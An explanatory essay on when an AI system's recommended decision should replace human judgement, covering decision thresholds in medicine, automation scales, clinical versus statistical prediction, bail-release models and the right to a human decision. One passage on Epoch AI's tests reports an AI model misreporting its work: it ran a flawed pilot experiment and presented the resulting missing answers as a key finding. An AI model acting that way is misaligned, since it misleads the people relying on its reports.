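# When an AI's recommended decision should replace human judgement, and what is lost

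## What it means for an AI to recommend a decision

An AI recommendation is an output of an AI system that names the choice a person should make. Examples include a hospital program's advice to a doctor to start a drug, a court tool's advice to a judge to release a defendant before trial, and a bank model's advice to a loan officer to refuse an application. A fact, a forecast or a list of options is not a recommendation, because the person still has to work out what to do. The decision-maker is the person who receives the recommendation and formally makes the choice. The affected person is the patient, defendant or applicant who lives with the result. Sometimes one person is both, as when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job.

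People disagree about how much weight an AI's recommendation should carry. The possibilities range from a recommendation that takes effect without anyone's approval to an AI that never names a choice. Much of the disagreement is about what goes into a recommendation, which includes more than facts.

### Describing, predicting and prescribing

A woman arrives at a hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal. The treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting and can cause serious bleeding. The scanner is broken tonight, so the doctor has to choose between treating her without a scan and waiting.

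Software can describe a patient's condition by reporting her heart rate, her oxygen level and the operation she had last month. It can predict, for example by putting the probability of a clot at 25%. Or it can prescribe, by recommending that she be given the anticoagulant. Business analysts use the same terms. Descriptive analytics reports last year's sales, predictive analytics forecasts next year's, and prescriptive analytics recommends the quantity to order.

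A prediction and a prescription can seem to conflict. If the woman has a 25% chance of a clot, the best single guess is that she doesn't have one. But the right advice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which the 25% doesn't measure. It may still be right to treat her if missing a clot does far more damage than an unneeded course of the drug.

Critics of prescriptive analytics have called its border with prediction ill-defined, and they have a point. A screen that turns red whenever the risk passes 20% is, for practical purposes, an instruction to the doctor, though somebody had to pick the 20%. *Rational decision making in medicine* places the threshold between the evidence, which comes in degrees, and the decision to act, which is a yes or a no.

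The two tasks also need different measures of success. In *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, Bertsimas and Kallus (2014) combined machine learning with operations research, the mathematics of running an organisation efficiently. They used a company's internal records and public data from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Google to prescribe operational decisions that beat baseline measures. They also devised a "coefficient of prescriptiveness" to measure how much the data improve the decision, modelled on R², the usual measure of how well a statistical model fits its data. A more accurate forecast does not raise the coefficient if the company would have placed the same order anyway.

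### How a program computes a recommendation

The standard method for recommending a decision comes from decision analysis, a discipline that Ronald Howard of Stanford named in 1966 and that builds on older work in probability and utility theory. The method is to list the possible actions, estimate the probability of each outcome under each action, assign a value to each outcome, and choose the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.

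For the woman with chest pain there are two actions and two possible states of her lungs, which makes four outcomes. Here are some invented values on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | She has a clot | She has no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 7 | 9 |
| Wait | 3 | 10 |

With a 25% probability of a clot, treating has an expected value of 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 9 = 8.5, compared with 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.25 for waiting. The program therefore recommends treatment by a narrow margin.

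Only two differences in that table do any work. If she has a clot, treatment lifts the outcome from 3 to 7, a benefit of 4. If she has none, treatment lowers it from 10 to 9, a harm of 1. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned these two quantities into a general rule, whose derivation Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out again. Write p for the probability of disease, B for the benefit and H for the harm. Treating beats waiting when

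p × B > (1 − p) × H

and rearranging gives

p > H / (H + B).

With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. The woman's probability of 0.25 is above it, so the advice is to treat. At 0.15, the expected benefit would be 0.6 and the expected harm 0.85, so the advice would be not to treat.

The ratio of benefit to harm sets the threshold, and it varies greatly across medicine. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, they want to be almost certain. The ratio can also vary between two patients with the same disease, since one who dreads bleeding more than the other has a higher threshold.

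Doctors decide partly by expected value. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians, written cases of pulmonary embolism and acute myeloid leukaemia. In the embolism cases, the researchers held the probability of a clot at 50% and changed the ratio of benefit to harm, which moves the treatment threshold. The share of participants who chose to treat rose and fell with the ratio. Yet a model that mixed calculation with intuition and anticipated regret fitted participants' choices better than the plain expected-value rule, even though the researchers had stated the calculated threshold before the first case of each disease.

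This was a small survey about hypothetical patients, but it shows how a doctor and a program could agree on every fact about the woman and still disagree about what to do. It isn't obvious which of them would be wrong. The researchers asked whether people depart from the expected-value rule because they calculate badly or because the rule fails to capture what they are trying to achieve.

The recipe is also limited to the actions on its list. Pauker and Kassirer's first model offered only treatment or no treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), their later paper, added testing, and with it a second threshold. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without a test above the upper one. Once the scanner is working again, the right advice for the same woman at the same 25% may well be to scan her.

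The person who builds the model can also set the problem up wrongly. Suppose that the woman did have a clot, took the drug for six months, and now wonders whether to stop. The "disease" is now a second clot, which is the event the drug is meant to prevent. If the formula includes that event both as the probability and as the bad outcome, it counts twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by taking the underlying condition as certain and asking how high the risk of a second clot must be to justify continuing the drug. If bleeding and clotting are equally bad, that threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. With made-up figures of 2% for serious bleeding and 80% for prevention, she should continue if her risk exceeds 2.5%. This threshold is never higher than the classic one, so a program that used the classic formula here could tell some patients to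 stop a drug that would have helped them, and nobody could spot the mistake from the recommendation alone.

### From advice to full automation

The arithmetic stays the same whether a doctor reads the answer on a screen or a pump acts on it. The difference lies in who has to agree before anything happens. The best-known scale for this comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people work remote-controlled underwater vehicles. It has ten levels, which carry over to the hospital like this:

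| Level | What happens to the woman with the suspected clot |
|---|---|
| 1 | The doctor does all the deciding. |
| 2 | The program sets out the options. |
| 3 | The program sets out the options and suggests treatment, which the doctor need not follow. |
| 4 | The program selects treatment, and the doctor may or may not carry it out. |
| 5 | The program selects treatment and starts it if the doctor approves. |
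| 6 | The program selects treatment and tells the doctor in time to stop it. |
| 7 | The program does the whole job and always tells the doctor afterwards. |
| 8 | The program does the whole job and tells the doctor only on request. |
| 9 | The program does the whole job and tells the doctor only if it determines that the doctor should know. |
| 10 | The program determines whether to act at all, and whether to tell anyone. |

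A recommendation in the ordinary sense sits at levels 3 and 4. Level 5 is borderline because the doctor still has to approve the decision, but may do so with one click on an order that the program has already filled in. From level 6 upwards the choice takes effect without a person's approval, which is what full automation means in the debate over AI advice. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Endsley and Kiris did so in their five-level scale of 1995, which appears in a report on aviation by the American research organisation MITRE. Their scale distinguishes a system whose actions a person can veto from a fully automated one, in which the person does nothing.

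A single ladder doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out in 2000 that automation can apply, to different degrees, to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. One hospital might let software collect the woman's readings and compute the 25% with no human involvement, while the doctor alone selects the treatment and a nurse gives it. Another might have a specialist estimate the probability by hand and let software apply the threshold. A recommendation belongs to the selection stage. Someone can therefore object to automating that stage without objecting to automating the analysis before it, and people who oppose AI recommendations often welcome AI forecasts.

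### Recommendations in conversation

The systems described so far make one kind of choice, in which people have listed the actions in advance and written down the values. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead learn from vast amounts of text and will recommend something on almost any matter a user brings up.

Many people ask AI what to do in their own lives. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do, with questions such as "Should I…?" Topics included relationships, careers, money and the law. It is less clear whether these requests make up a growing share of use. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of the subjective personal questions people ask language models,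 found that such questions rose from 7.3% to 13.0% of the prompts its participants donated. But the rise is not statistically significant, and the data for the earliest period consist of 82 messages from three people.

Advice also takes a less fixed form in conversation. *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* (2026) looked at how people talk each other through choices, and distinguished the roles of co-decider, recommender and advisor. A chatbot can switch between these roles within a minute. If it lists the options and the user types "so what would you do?", its next reply moves from level 2 of the ladder to level 3.

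What a model recommends, and how, depends on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put 19 mental health cases to 41 language models, with the same clinical information coming from a clinician, a caregiver or the person affected. Across 35,055 answers, many models gave clinicians something like a colleague's consultation and gave lay users simpler, more hedged advice. The models mostly recommended options that they also rated well when asked for ratings separately. But when the question asked for a particular type of intervention, they more often recommended, as initial choices, options they had rated below zero, usually with conditions attached. The most likely reason is that such a question narrows the options, as when someone asks which drug to take and so rules out taking none.

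In casual use, a language model often recommends the anticoagulant without stating a probability or a value, which makes the advice harder to dispute. A doctor who disagrees with the threshold program can find out whether the disagreement is over the 25% or the ratio of 4 to 1, but may have to guess when the advice is a paragraph of prose from a chatbot. If asked for numbers, the chatbot will usually give some, but they may not be the ones that led to the advice, if any numbers did.

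### When a recommendation counts as wrong

Overriding a recommendation means doing something other than what the AI recommended. Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is overriding a right one. Knowing how often people follow an AI isn't enough to tell how often they make either mistake. Suppose that a program gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A doctor who always follows it makes ten errors, all from over-reliance. A doctor who overrides it in ten cases picked at random will, on average, correct one of its errors and spoil nine of its right answers, for a total of 18 errors. Overriding reduces errors only if the doctor overrides more wrong recommendations than right ones.

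Counting errors like this requires a ground truth, a later or independent fact that shows whether a decision was right. For the woman with chest pain, a scan the next morning might supply one. If the scan shows no clot, the advice to treat her was wrong in hindsight, because treatment exposed her to a risk of bleeding with no benefit. But the advice was right given what anyone could know that night. Of 100 patients like her, 25 have a clot and gain 4 points each from treatment, while 75 have none and lose 1 point each, so treating them all produces a net gain of 25 points. A study that scores advice against the scan and one that scores it against the best policy can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same doctor.

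For many decisions, no later evidence shows whether the choice was right. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial, and if a man leaves his job on a chatbot's advice, nobody finds out how his life would have gone had he stayed. Researchers can still compare the advice with expert opinion, but this only measures agreement with experts, who may also be wrong.

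### Four views

One view is that either a person or an AI should make a given kind of decision, depending on which is more accurate, even if that means full automation. Defenders of human control hold that a person should always make the final decision, treating the AI's recommendation as advice they can override. Others would let the AI decide some cases and pass the rest to a person, a design known as deferral. Some would have the AI supply facts, forecasts and arguments but never recommend one option.

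These views differ partly over values, because somebody has to decide that a missed clot is four times as bad as a needless treatment, and that choice affects whose goals the recommendation serves. They also differ over evidence about whether people who override an AI improve or worsen the results, whether people still make up their own minds after seeing its answer, and whether they can still notice its mistakes after years of taking its advice. The views also differ over who should answer for the harm when a patient bleeds or goes home with a clot in her lungs.

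## The case for following whichever source is more accurate

Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 cases of suspected lung clots. Its doctors chose wrongly in 200 of them, and a program working from the same records would have chosen wrongly in 100. People who think accuracy should settle the matter would say the doctors should follow the program from now on. A doctor who keeps deciding alone makes, on average, one extra mistake for every ten patients, and the patients suffer the consequences. In their view, her experience and her wish to decide matter only to the extent that they reduce mistakes.

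By the same reasoning, the hospital should switch the program off if it had been the one to make the 200 mistakes. A careful defender would also compare the total harm the mistakes cause, not just their number. Defenders grant that the doctor will sometimes be right where the program is wrong, but overriding it helps only if she can pick out those cases. People seem to find this hard. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a review for general readers in In-Mind, lists experiments in which people assisted by an AI more accurate than they were did worse than the AI alone.

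### Clinicians against formulas

The argument is older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of forecasting from the same facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the case, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, someone puts the facts into an equation or another fixed procedure and accepts the result. Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

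Some of the winning formulas were very simple. Psychiatric hospitals routinely used a personality questionnaire to tell whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic. In the 1960s the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested a formula that added three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracted two others, and classed the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. It was right for about 70% of 861 patients. The 29 clinicians who judged the same questionnaires averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

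Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the field again in *Science* in 1989, when there were nearly 100 comparisons, and gave some reasons for the result. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a clinician's answer shifts with tiredness and with the patients they have seen recently. A formula also weights each fact by how well it has predicted the outcome in the past. Clinicians often never find out what happened to the people they assessed, so they have little chance to learn which facts matter.

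Meehl had allowed for exceptions. An equation might give a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation. Dawes, Faust and Meehl agreed, but said that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. They thought clinicians who overrode it only rarely might do better than the formula, but said nobody had tested this properly.

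The largest count of such studies, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were in 6% to 16%. The gap remained even when the clinicians were experienced. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although one would expect an interview to help them pick up what a formula misses. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, sorted the same literature into 64 studies in favour of the formula, 64 rough ties and 8 in favour of the clinicians.

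In about half of the studies, the two methods were about equally accurate, so a patient would have lost little under either, and the case for the formula is that it's cheaper. The studies also asked fixed questions with known answers, and they tested forecasts rather than decisions.

### A release rule for New York's courts

Researchers can use bail cases to test decisions as well as forecasts. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of about 555,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, whom judges had either released before trial or kept in jail. They trained a machine-learning model on part of the data on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. The model's inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age.

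They then simulated a rule that releases defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, until the share left in jail equals the share the judges had jailed. They estimated that this would cut crime, which in the paper chiefly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7%. A more lenient version would leave the crime rate unchanged and jail up to 41.9% fewer people. The judges made their worst mistakes with the most dangerous defendants. They released nearly half of the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

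The serious problem with such estimates is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man because he seemed drunk or hostile in court, which the records don't show. The headline figures assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded risk. If judges do notice something useful, that assumption makes the rule look better than it is.

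Kleinberg and colleagues solved part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, since courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 20 of them miss their court date. A stricter judge with similar defendants releases 80, and 17 miss theirs. The model then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes of all 90 are on record, so if six of those ten had missed court, the model's choices would leave 80 people free and 14 missed dates. That is three fewer missed dates than under the stricter judge, with the same number of people in jail, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

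In the real data, too, the model chose the extra people to jail better than the stricter judges had. This is good evidence that a rule could improve on judges who want to jail more people. It is weaker evidence for releasing people whom even lenient judges jail, because the method can only move people from the released group to jail. The 41.9% figure is therefore better supported for defendants near the margin than for those whom nearly every judge detained.

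In the working-paper version, Kleinberg and colleagues reported similar gains in a national dataset and examined why judges err. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that judges respond to noise, or details unrelated to risk, as if it were informative. This fits what Dawes, Faust and Meehl had said about clinicians. It is also evidence against the idea that judges depart from the model because of private insight, though some departures may reflect goals that the rule leaves out.

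### Newer systems, and work without a fixed answer

Unlike Meehl's formulas, which used facts that people had already collected, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) chooses which facts to collect. It coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports the results of a comparison with physicians, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

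The size of the gap depends partly on which doctors the system is compared with. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025), King and Nori reported that an earlier version scored up to 85% on the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians, who had no access to books or colleagues. Physicians who could look things up came closer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that specialists or whole teams normally handle cases this hard, and the study included no specialists. Someone who wants to follow the more accurate source needs to know how the system compares with the doctor the patient would otherwise see. That should be a specialist for a patient with a rare disease, but it may well be a generalist for a patient in an emergency department at night, and in that case the comparison of 80% with 47% is more useful.

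The test was also a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the test did not establish what would happen to patients, and Microsoft plans a hospital study. A correct diagnosis is usually valuable, but how valuable depends on the treatment that follows. However, the study probably understates what such systems can do now. Much of the gain came from the underlying language models, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than the best ones tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

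Results differ for open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of six leading models on tasks that employees do at Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI. People graded the output against the standard that Epoch expects of its staff, and no model met it on any task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying important findings.

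*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes one such failure from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. In general, the AIs did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that call for judgement. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the staff now partly automate it.

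All of this is consistent with the accuracy view. Epoch hands the chart to AI and keeps the experiments, as the view recommends. But the view relies heavily on someone having measured accuracy for the task in question. A benchmark score is no substitute, since the two models that Hong found 17 points apart are roughly level on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Nor is the models' own judgement, since they preferred their own output to better human work.

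### What the AI adds to what a person knows

So far the contest has been between a person and a machine. In practice the person often sees the machine's answer and also knows something that it doesn't, so the choice is between the AI alone and the person with the AI. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically when each gives better decisions. They measure quality by expected loss, the average cost of errors, and show that

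gain from seeing the AI's answer = value of what the AI adds − penalty for misusing it.

The first term, the value, is how much the loss would fall if the person combined the AI's answer with her own information perfectly. The second, the penalty, is the extra loss because she combines them imperfectly. If the penalty is bigger than the value, she would have decided better without the AI.

An AI that isn't much use alone can still add a lot to human judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy ones. Because healthy people far outnumber sick ones, a flag from either means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If the two rely on unrelated evidence and both flag the same patient, the chance rises to 83.1%.

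But suppose that the doctor and the AI are both reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, and that they always flag the same patients. Then the second flag adds no information, and the chance that the patient is ill is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the AI for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83.1% and may treat a patient who is very probably healthy. The doctor has in effect counted the same evidence twice, a mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

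How much damage this does depends on the overlap, written λ, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The model describes information by its precision, which is higher when there is less noise. Write τ0 for the precision of what anyone would know before looking at the case, τH for the person's own information, and τA for the AI's. The expected losses are

- person alone: 1 / (τ0 + τH)
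- AI alone: 1 / (τ0 + τA)
- person who double-counts: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The formulas give the following losses when the overlap is 0.6 and τ0 and τH are both 1. The last column shows the loss for someone who allows for the overlap perfectly.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Person who uses the AI perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
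| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

In the top row, where the AI is weak, the person who double-counts the shared evidence would do slightly better to ignore the AI. In the middle row, the AI is exactly as good as the person, and together they beat either alone, even with the double-counting. In the bottom row, the AI alone beats the person who double-counts. As the AI improves, her private information makes up less of what the two know between them, but she still gives the shared evidence too much weight.

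When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. When it is high (above 0.75 with these values), a person using the AI never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, so the best arrangement switches from the person alone to the AI alone as soon as the AI is more accurate. Amin and colleagues conclude that in every case, full automation eventually becomes the best arrangement if the AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't.

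The most important assumption behind that conclusion is that people fail to learn. As the last column shows, a person who uses the AI perfectly is never worse than the AI alone, so automation wins only because of that failure. The paper therefore suggests training people to recognise overlap and training AI systems to predict what people miss. It also assumes that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves, on the grounds that a better AI draws more evidence from the same pool. But new sensors could change the pool, and so could a doctor who stops reading the X-ray and spends the time talking to the patient.

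Another condition, which gets less attention, is that the AI must have access to enough of the relevant evidence. In the model, it can improve only until it has taken in all the evidence available to it. If a lot of the relevant evidence never reaches a computer, the AI may hit that limit before it overtakes the person who double-counts, and then automation is never the better choice. The paper has no data on whether this is so for bedside medicine or bail. The model also assumes that the person and the AI have the same objective, and that the person knows how accurate each of them is.

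"AI alone" here includes a doctor who adopts the AI's answer every time, because her expected loss is the same as that of a program acting without her. The model therefore gives her a reason to stop mixing her judgement with the AI's once the AI is good enough, but it leaves open whether she should stay involved.

### Raz on when a directive binds

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz reached a similar position without statistics. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he asks how one person could have the right to tell another what to do. He answers that a directive normally has authority over someone if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following it than by working out for herself what they require. For a doctor, these reasons include her patient's health. If she serves it better by following a program's dosing instructions than by calculating doses herself, the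 instructions pass Raz's test.

On this account, a binding directive replaces her own weighing of the case, so she shouldn't treat it as one more consideration. Raz's argument for this resembles the hospital's arithmetic. If she gives the authority's opinion extra weight but still goes her own way whenever she feels sure enough, her error rate falls to the authority's only in the cases where she ends up agreeing with it. She still errs at her own higher rate in the rest. She would therefore do better to defer every time.

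Raz's argument applies to a person who has no other relevant information. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the AI's evidence already includes everything she knows. When she has seen something that the program hasn't, such as the broken leg, always deferring to the program wastes that information.

Another difficulty is what to do when the source is obviously wrong. Raz compared obvious mistakes to errors in a long sum. If all but exactly one of the numbers are whole and that one is a decimal fraction, a whole-number answer must be wrong, and anyone can see this without redoing the addition. Other errors may be much larger but take a full recalculation to find. Raz left open whether a clearly wrong directive binds, but argued that people could refuse to follow clear mistakes without going back to judging every case on its merits. A doctor could likewise reject a dose of 100 times the usual maximum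 and follow the program otherwise.

Authority of this kind also varies from person to person. Raz thought a government's drug safety rules might bind most people but not an expert pharmacologist. By the same reasoning, MAI-DxO might have authority over a generalist on a hard case but not over a specialist in the relevant disease.

Philosophers have since extended the account to belief, and from there to AI. Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that a person should let another's belief replace her own reasons if she is more likely to reach the truth that way. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems can be authorities in this sense, against the objection that they have no beliefs or intentions to pass on. Benjamin Lange agrees in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that some systems qualify, but denies that users should therefore replace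 their own reasons. Because these systems are opaque and give few signs when they fail, Lange thinks users should weigh an AI's output together with everything else they know. This is better than simple deference for someone who weighs well, but the model of Amin and colleagues implies that it can be worse for someone who double-counts.

Raz limited the account to matters on which acting for the best reasons is more important than deciding for oneself, and a source's accuracy can't override that limit. Dosing a blood thinner is presumably such a matter, but choosing whom to marry probably isn't, even if a program could predict happy marriages better than the couple can. Many medical choices fall between the two. A patient might reasonably let a program set her chemotherapy dose but decide for herself whether to have another round.

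## The case for keeping the final decision with a person

Even if the hospital's program makes half as many mistakes as its doctors, many people would still want a doctor to make the final decision. Some expect her to catch the program's mistakes, and a study that counts errors could prove them wrong. Others might accept every figure in the study and still want her to decide, because they think patients deserve to be heard by a person, or because they fear that a hospital that gives up human judgement won't get it back. Counting errors can show how many more mistakes would result from acting on these reasons, but not whether the reasons are good.

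### Facts the program doesn't have

A doctor may learn a decisive fact that the program lacks, like the broken leg that keeps Paul Meehl's professor away from the cinema. For example, the sister of the woman with the suspected lung clot might mention that the woman fell and hit her head yesterday, which makes an anticoagulant much more dangerous. If the fall isn't in her record, the doctor should ignore the program's advice to treat.

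It is harder to say whether doctors should be free to override the formula whenever they think they have found such a fact. In 1954, Meehl proposed keeping a record of the cases in which the clinician says "this one is different" and counting how often the clinician is right. If the formula still does better in those cases, he argued, the hospital should ignore the clinician's objections.

Meehl warned that people see exceptions too often, and a hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a hidden fact that makes a program's advice wrong, and the advice is right for the other 980. The doctor spots 16 of the 20, but she also sees an exception in 5% of the ordinary cases, or 49 patients. If she overrides the program each time, she corrects 16 decisions and spoils 49. She would do more good than harm only if she wrongly saw exceptions in fewer than about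 1.6% of ordinary cases.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, objects that Meehl rigged the contest by scoring it on averages. Take a group of people whose recorded facts are identical, and let q be the share of them who relapse. If everyone in the group gets the same forecast p, and the penalty for a forecast is the square of its error, then the average penalty is

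q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. If 30% relapse, the best forecast is 30%. Statistical rules estimate exactly this rate, so a clinician with the same facts can at most match a good one. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score already fixes the best method.

The proof applies only when both sides have the same facts, so it doesn't cover the broken-leg case, where the person knows something the model doesn't. Recht also says that people care more about their own case than about the average. That's true, but a patient who can't tell whether she is an exception has a selfish reason to prefer the method with the lower average error.

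People who talk to those they decide about often have information that the software lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines a trial at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers chose how to help them. The advisers held 5,269 meetings and picked from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's schedule. For five of these actions, the advisers' choice of whom to help was related to students' later results in a way that the recorded data couldn't explain. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career goals. The researchers estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted" using such knowledge, though they stress that their test can't prove expertise.

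The advisers learned these things by asking questions, and software can now do that too. Microsoft's diagnostic system questions its simulated patients, and a language model can read a whole medical file, including the free-text notes that Meehl's formulas couldn't use. The AI also has to recognise that a fact matters, and the evidence that it can is mixed. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested whether language models recognise when a documented professional exception applies. The models missed an exception in 3.5% of the relevant answers and wrongly invoked one in 1.3%, so their more common error was the opposite of the one Meehl's clinicians made. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports systematic failures on rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. In an invented law on spacecraft crews, models had most trouble with a clause that exempted veteran pilots from everything else. The paper makes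 no claim about legal reasoning in general.

A doctor can therefore still add something, but this is mainly a reason for her to report what she knows. She could add the fall to the record and let the program update its advice. She needs the final say only if the program can't take in the new fact or handles it badly, and both problems should become rarer as AI improves.

### A hearing and an explanation

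The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person checked. Cases like this have led to calls for a right to a human decision, and European data protection law contains a version of it. The moral claim is that an institution owes people like Taylor someone who can listen to their objections and explain the outcome.

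The law professor Aziz Huq (2020) rejects the right in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He points out that people design and train every such program, so the right has to mean a human decision made after the program's. He compares Catherine Taylor with an imagined Elizabeth Taylor, whom the program correctly refused but who appeals with a false story. A reviewer can't easily tell the two apart, and wealth or education may determine who appeals. When someone like Elizabeth wins, she takes help that could have gone to someone in need. Huq expects human review to add more errors than it removes, and would rather correct the data so that people like Catherine don't have to appeal.

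This is a good reply to anyone who wants human review for the sake of accuracy, but Catherine could accept all of it and still feel that someone should have listened to her.

Huq answers that too. An official who ranks people quickly, and perhaps takes a dislike to them, can be more humiliating than a machine. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot find it easier to talk to than a person because they don't feel judged. Many defendants find courts as baffling as any algorithm could be. States also often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. An algorithm at least has its designers' reasons behind it.

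These points show that a human decision can fail to respect someone and that an automated one might succeed, but not that nobody owes Taylor an explanation. Officials' habit of not giving reasons is weak evidence that they don't have to give them, and the designers' reasons for running background checks don't explain why the check flagged her. Huq admits in a footnote to having no complete response to the claim that a state's moral authority depends on letting citizens take part in decisions about them.

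He also makes a large exception for decisions with an ethical component, which he thinks machines are unfit to make now or in the foreseeable future. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. If they are right, the exception may cover much of what courts and welfare offices do. Even a bail decision, which seems to be only a prediction, requires someone to decide how much risk justifies jailing a person who hasn't been convicted.

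A person can sign a decision without having considered the case closely. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment-benefit hearings and recommend a ruling, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if they agreed. The referee would formally make the decision, but if a claimant asked why her evidence wasn't enough, a referee who had spent five minutes on the case might have little to tell her beyond the tool's analysis.

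The argument from reasons therefore supports having someone who understands the case well enough to explain it and has the power to change the result. This requirement is narrower than putting a person in charge of every case, but also more demanding. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, defend an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of the systems themselves. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the existing right to a human decision has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and proposes involving people "before, after, and above the loop" as well as in it.

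If institutions owe the hearing to the affected person, she should presumably be able to turn it down. The woman with the suspected clot may prefer whichever source is right more often. Someone about to lose her housing may want to have a person hear her case, even at a somewhat higher risk of losing. Accuracy figures would help each of them choose, but can't show that either choice is mistaken. The matter is less simple when other people bear the risk, as when a court releases a dangerous defendant.

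### The same mistake everywhere

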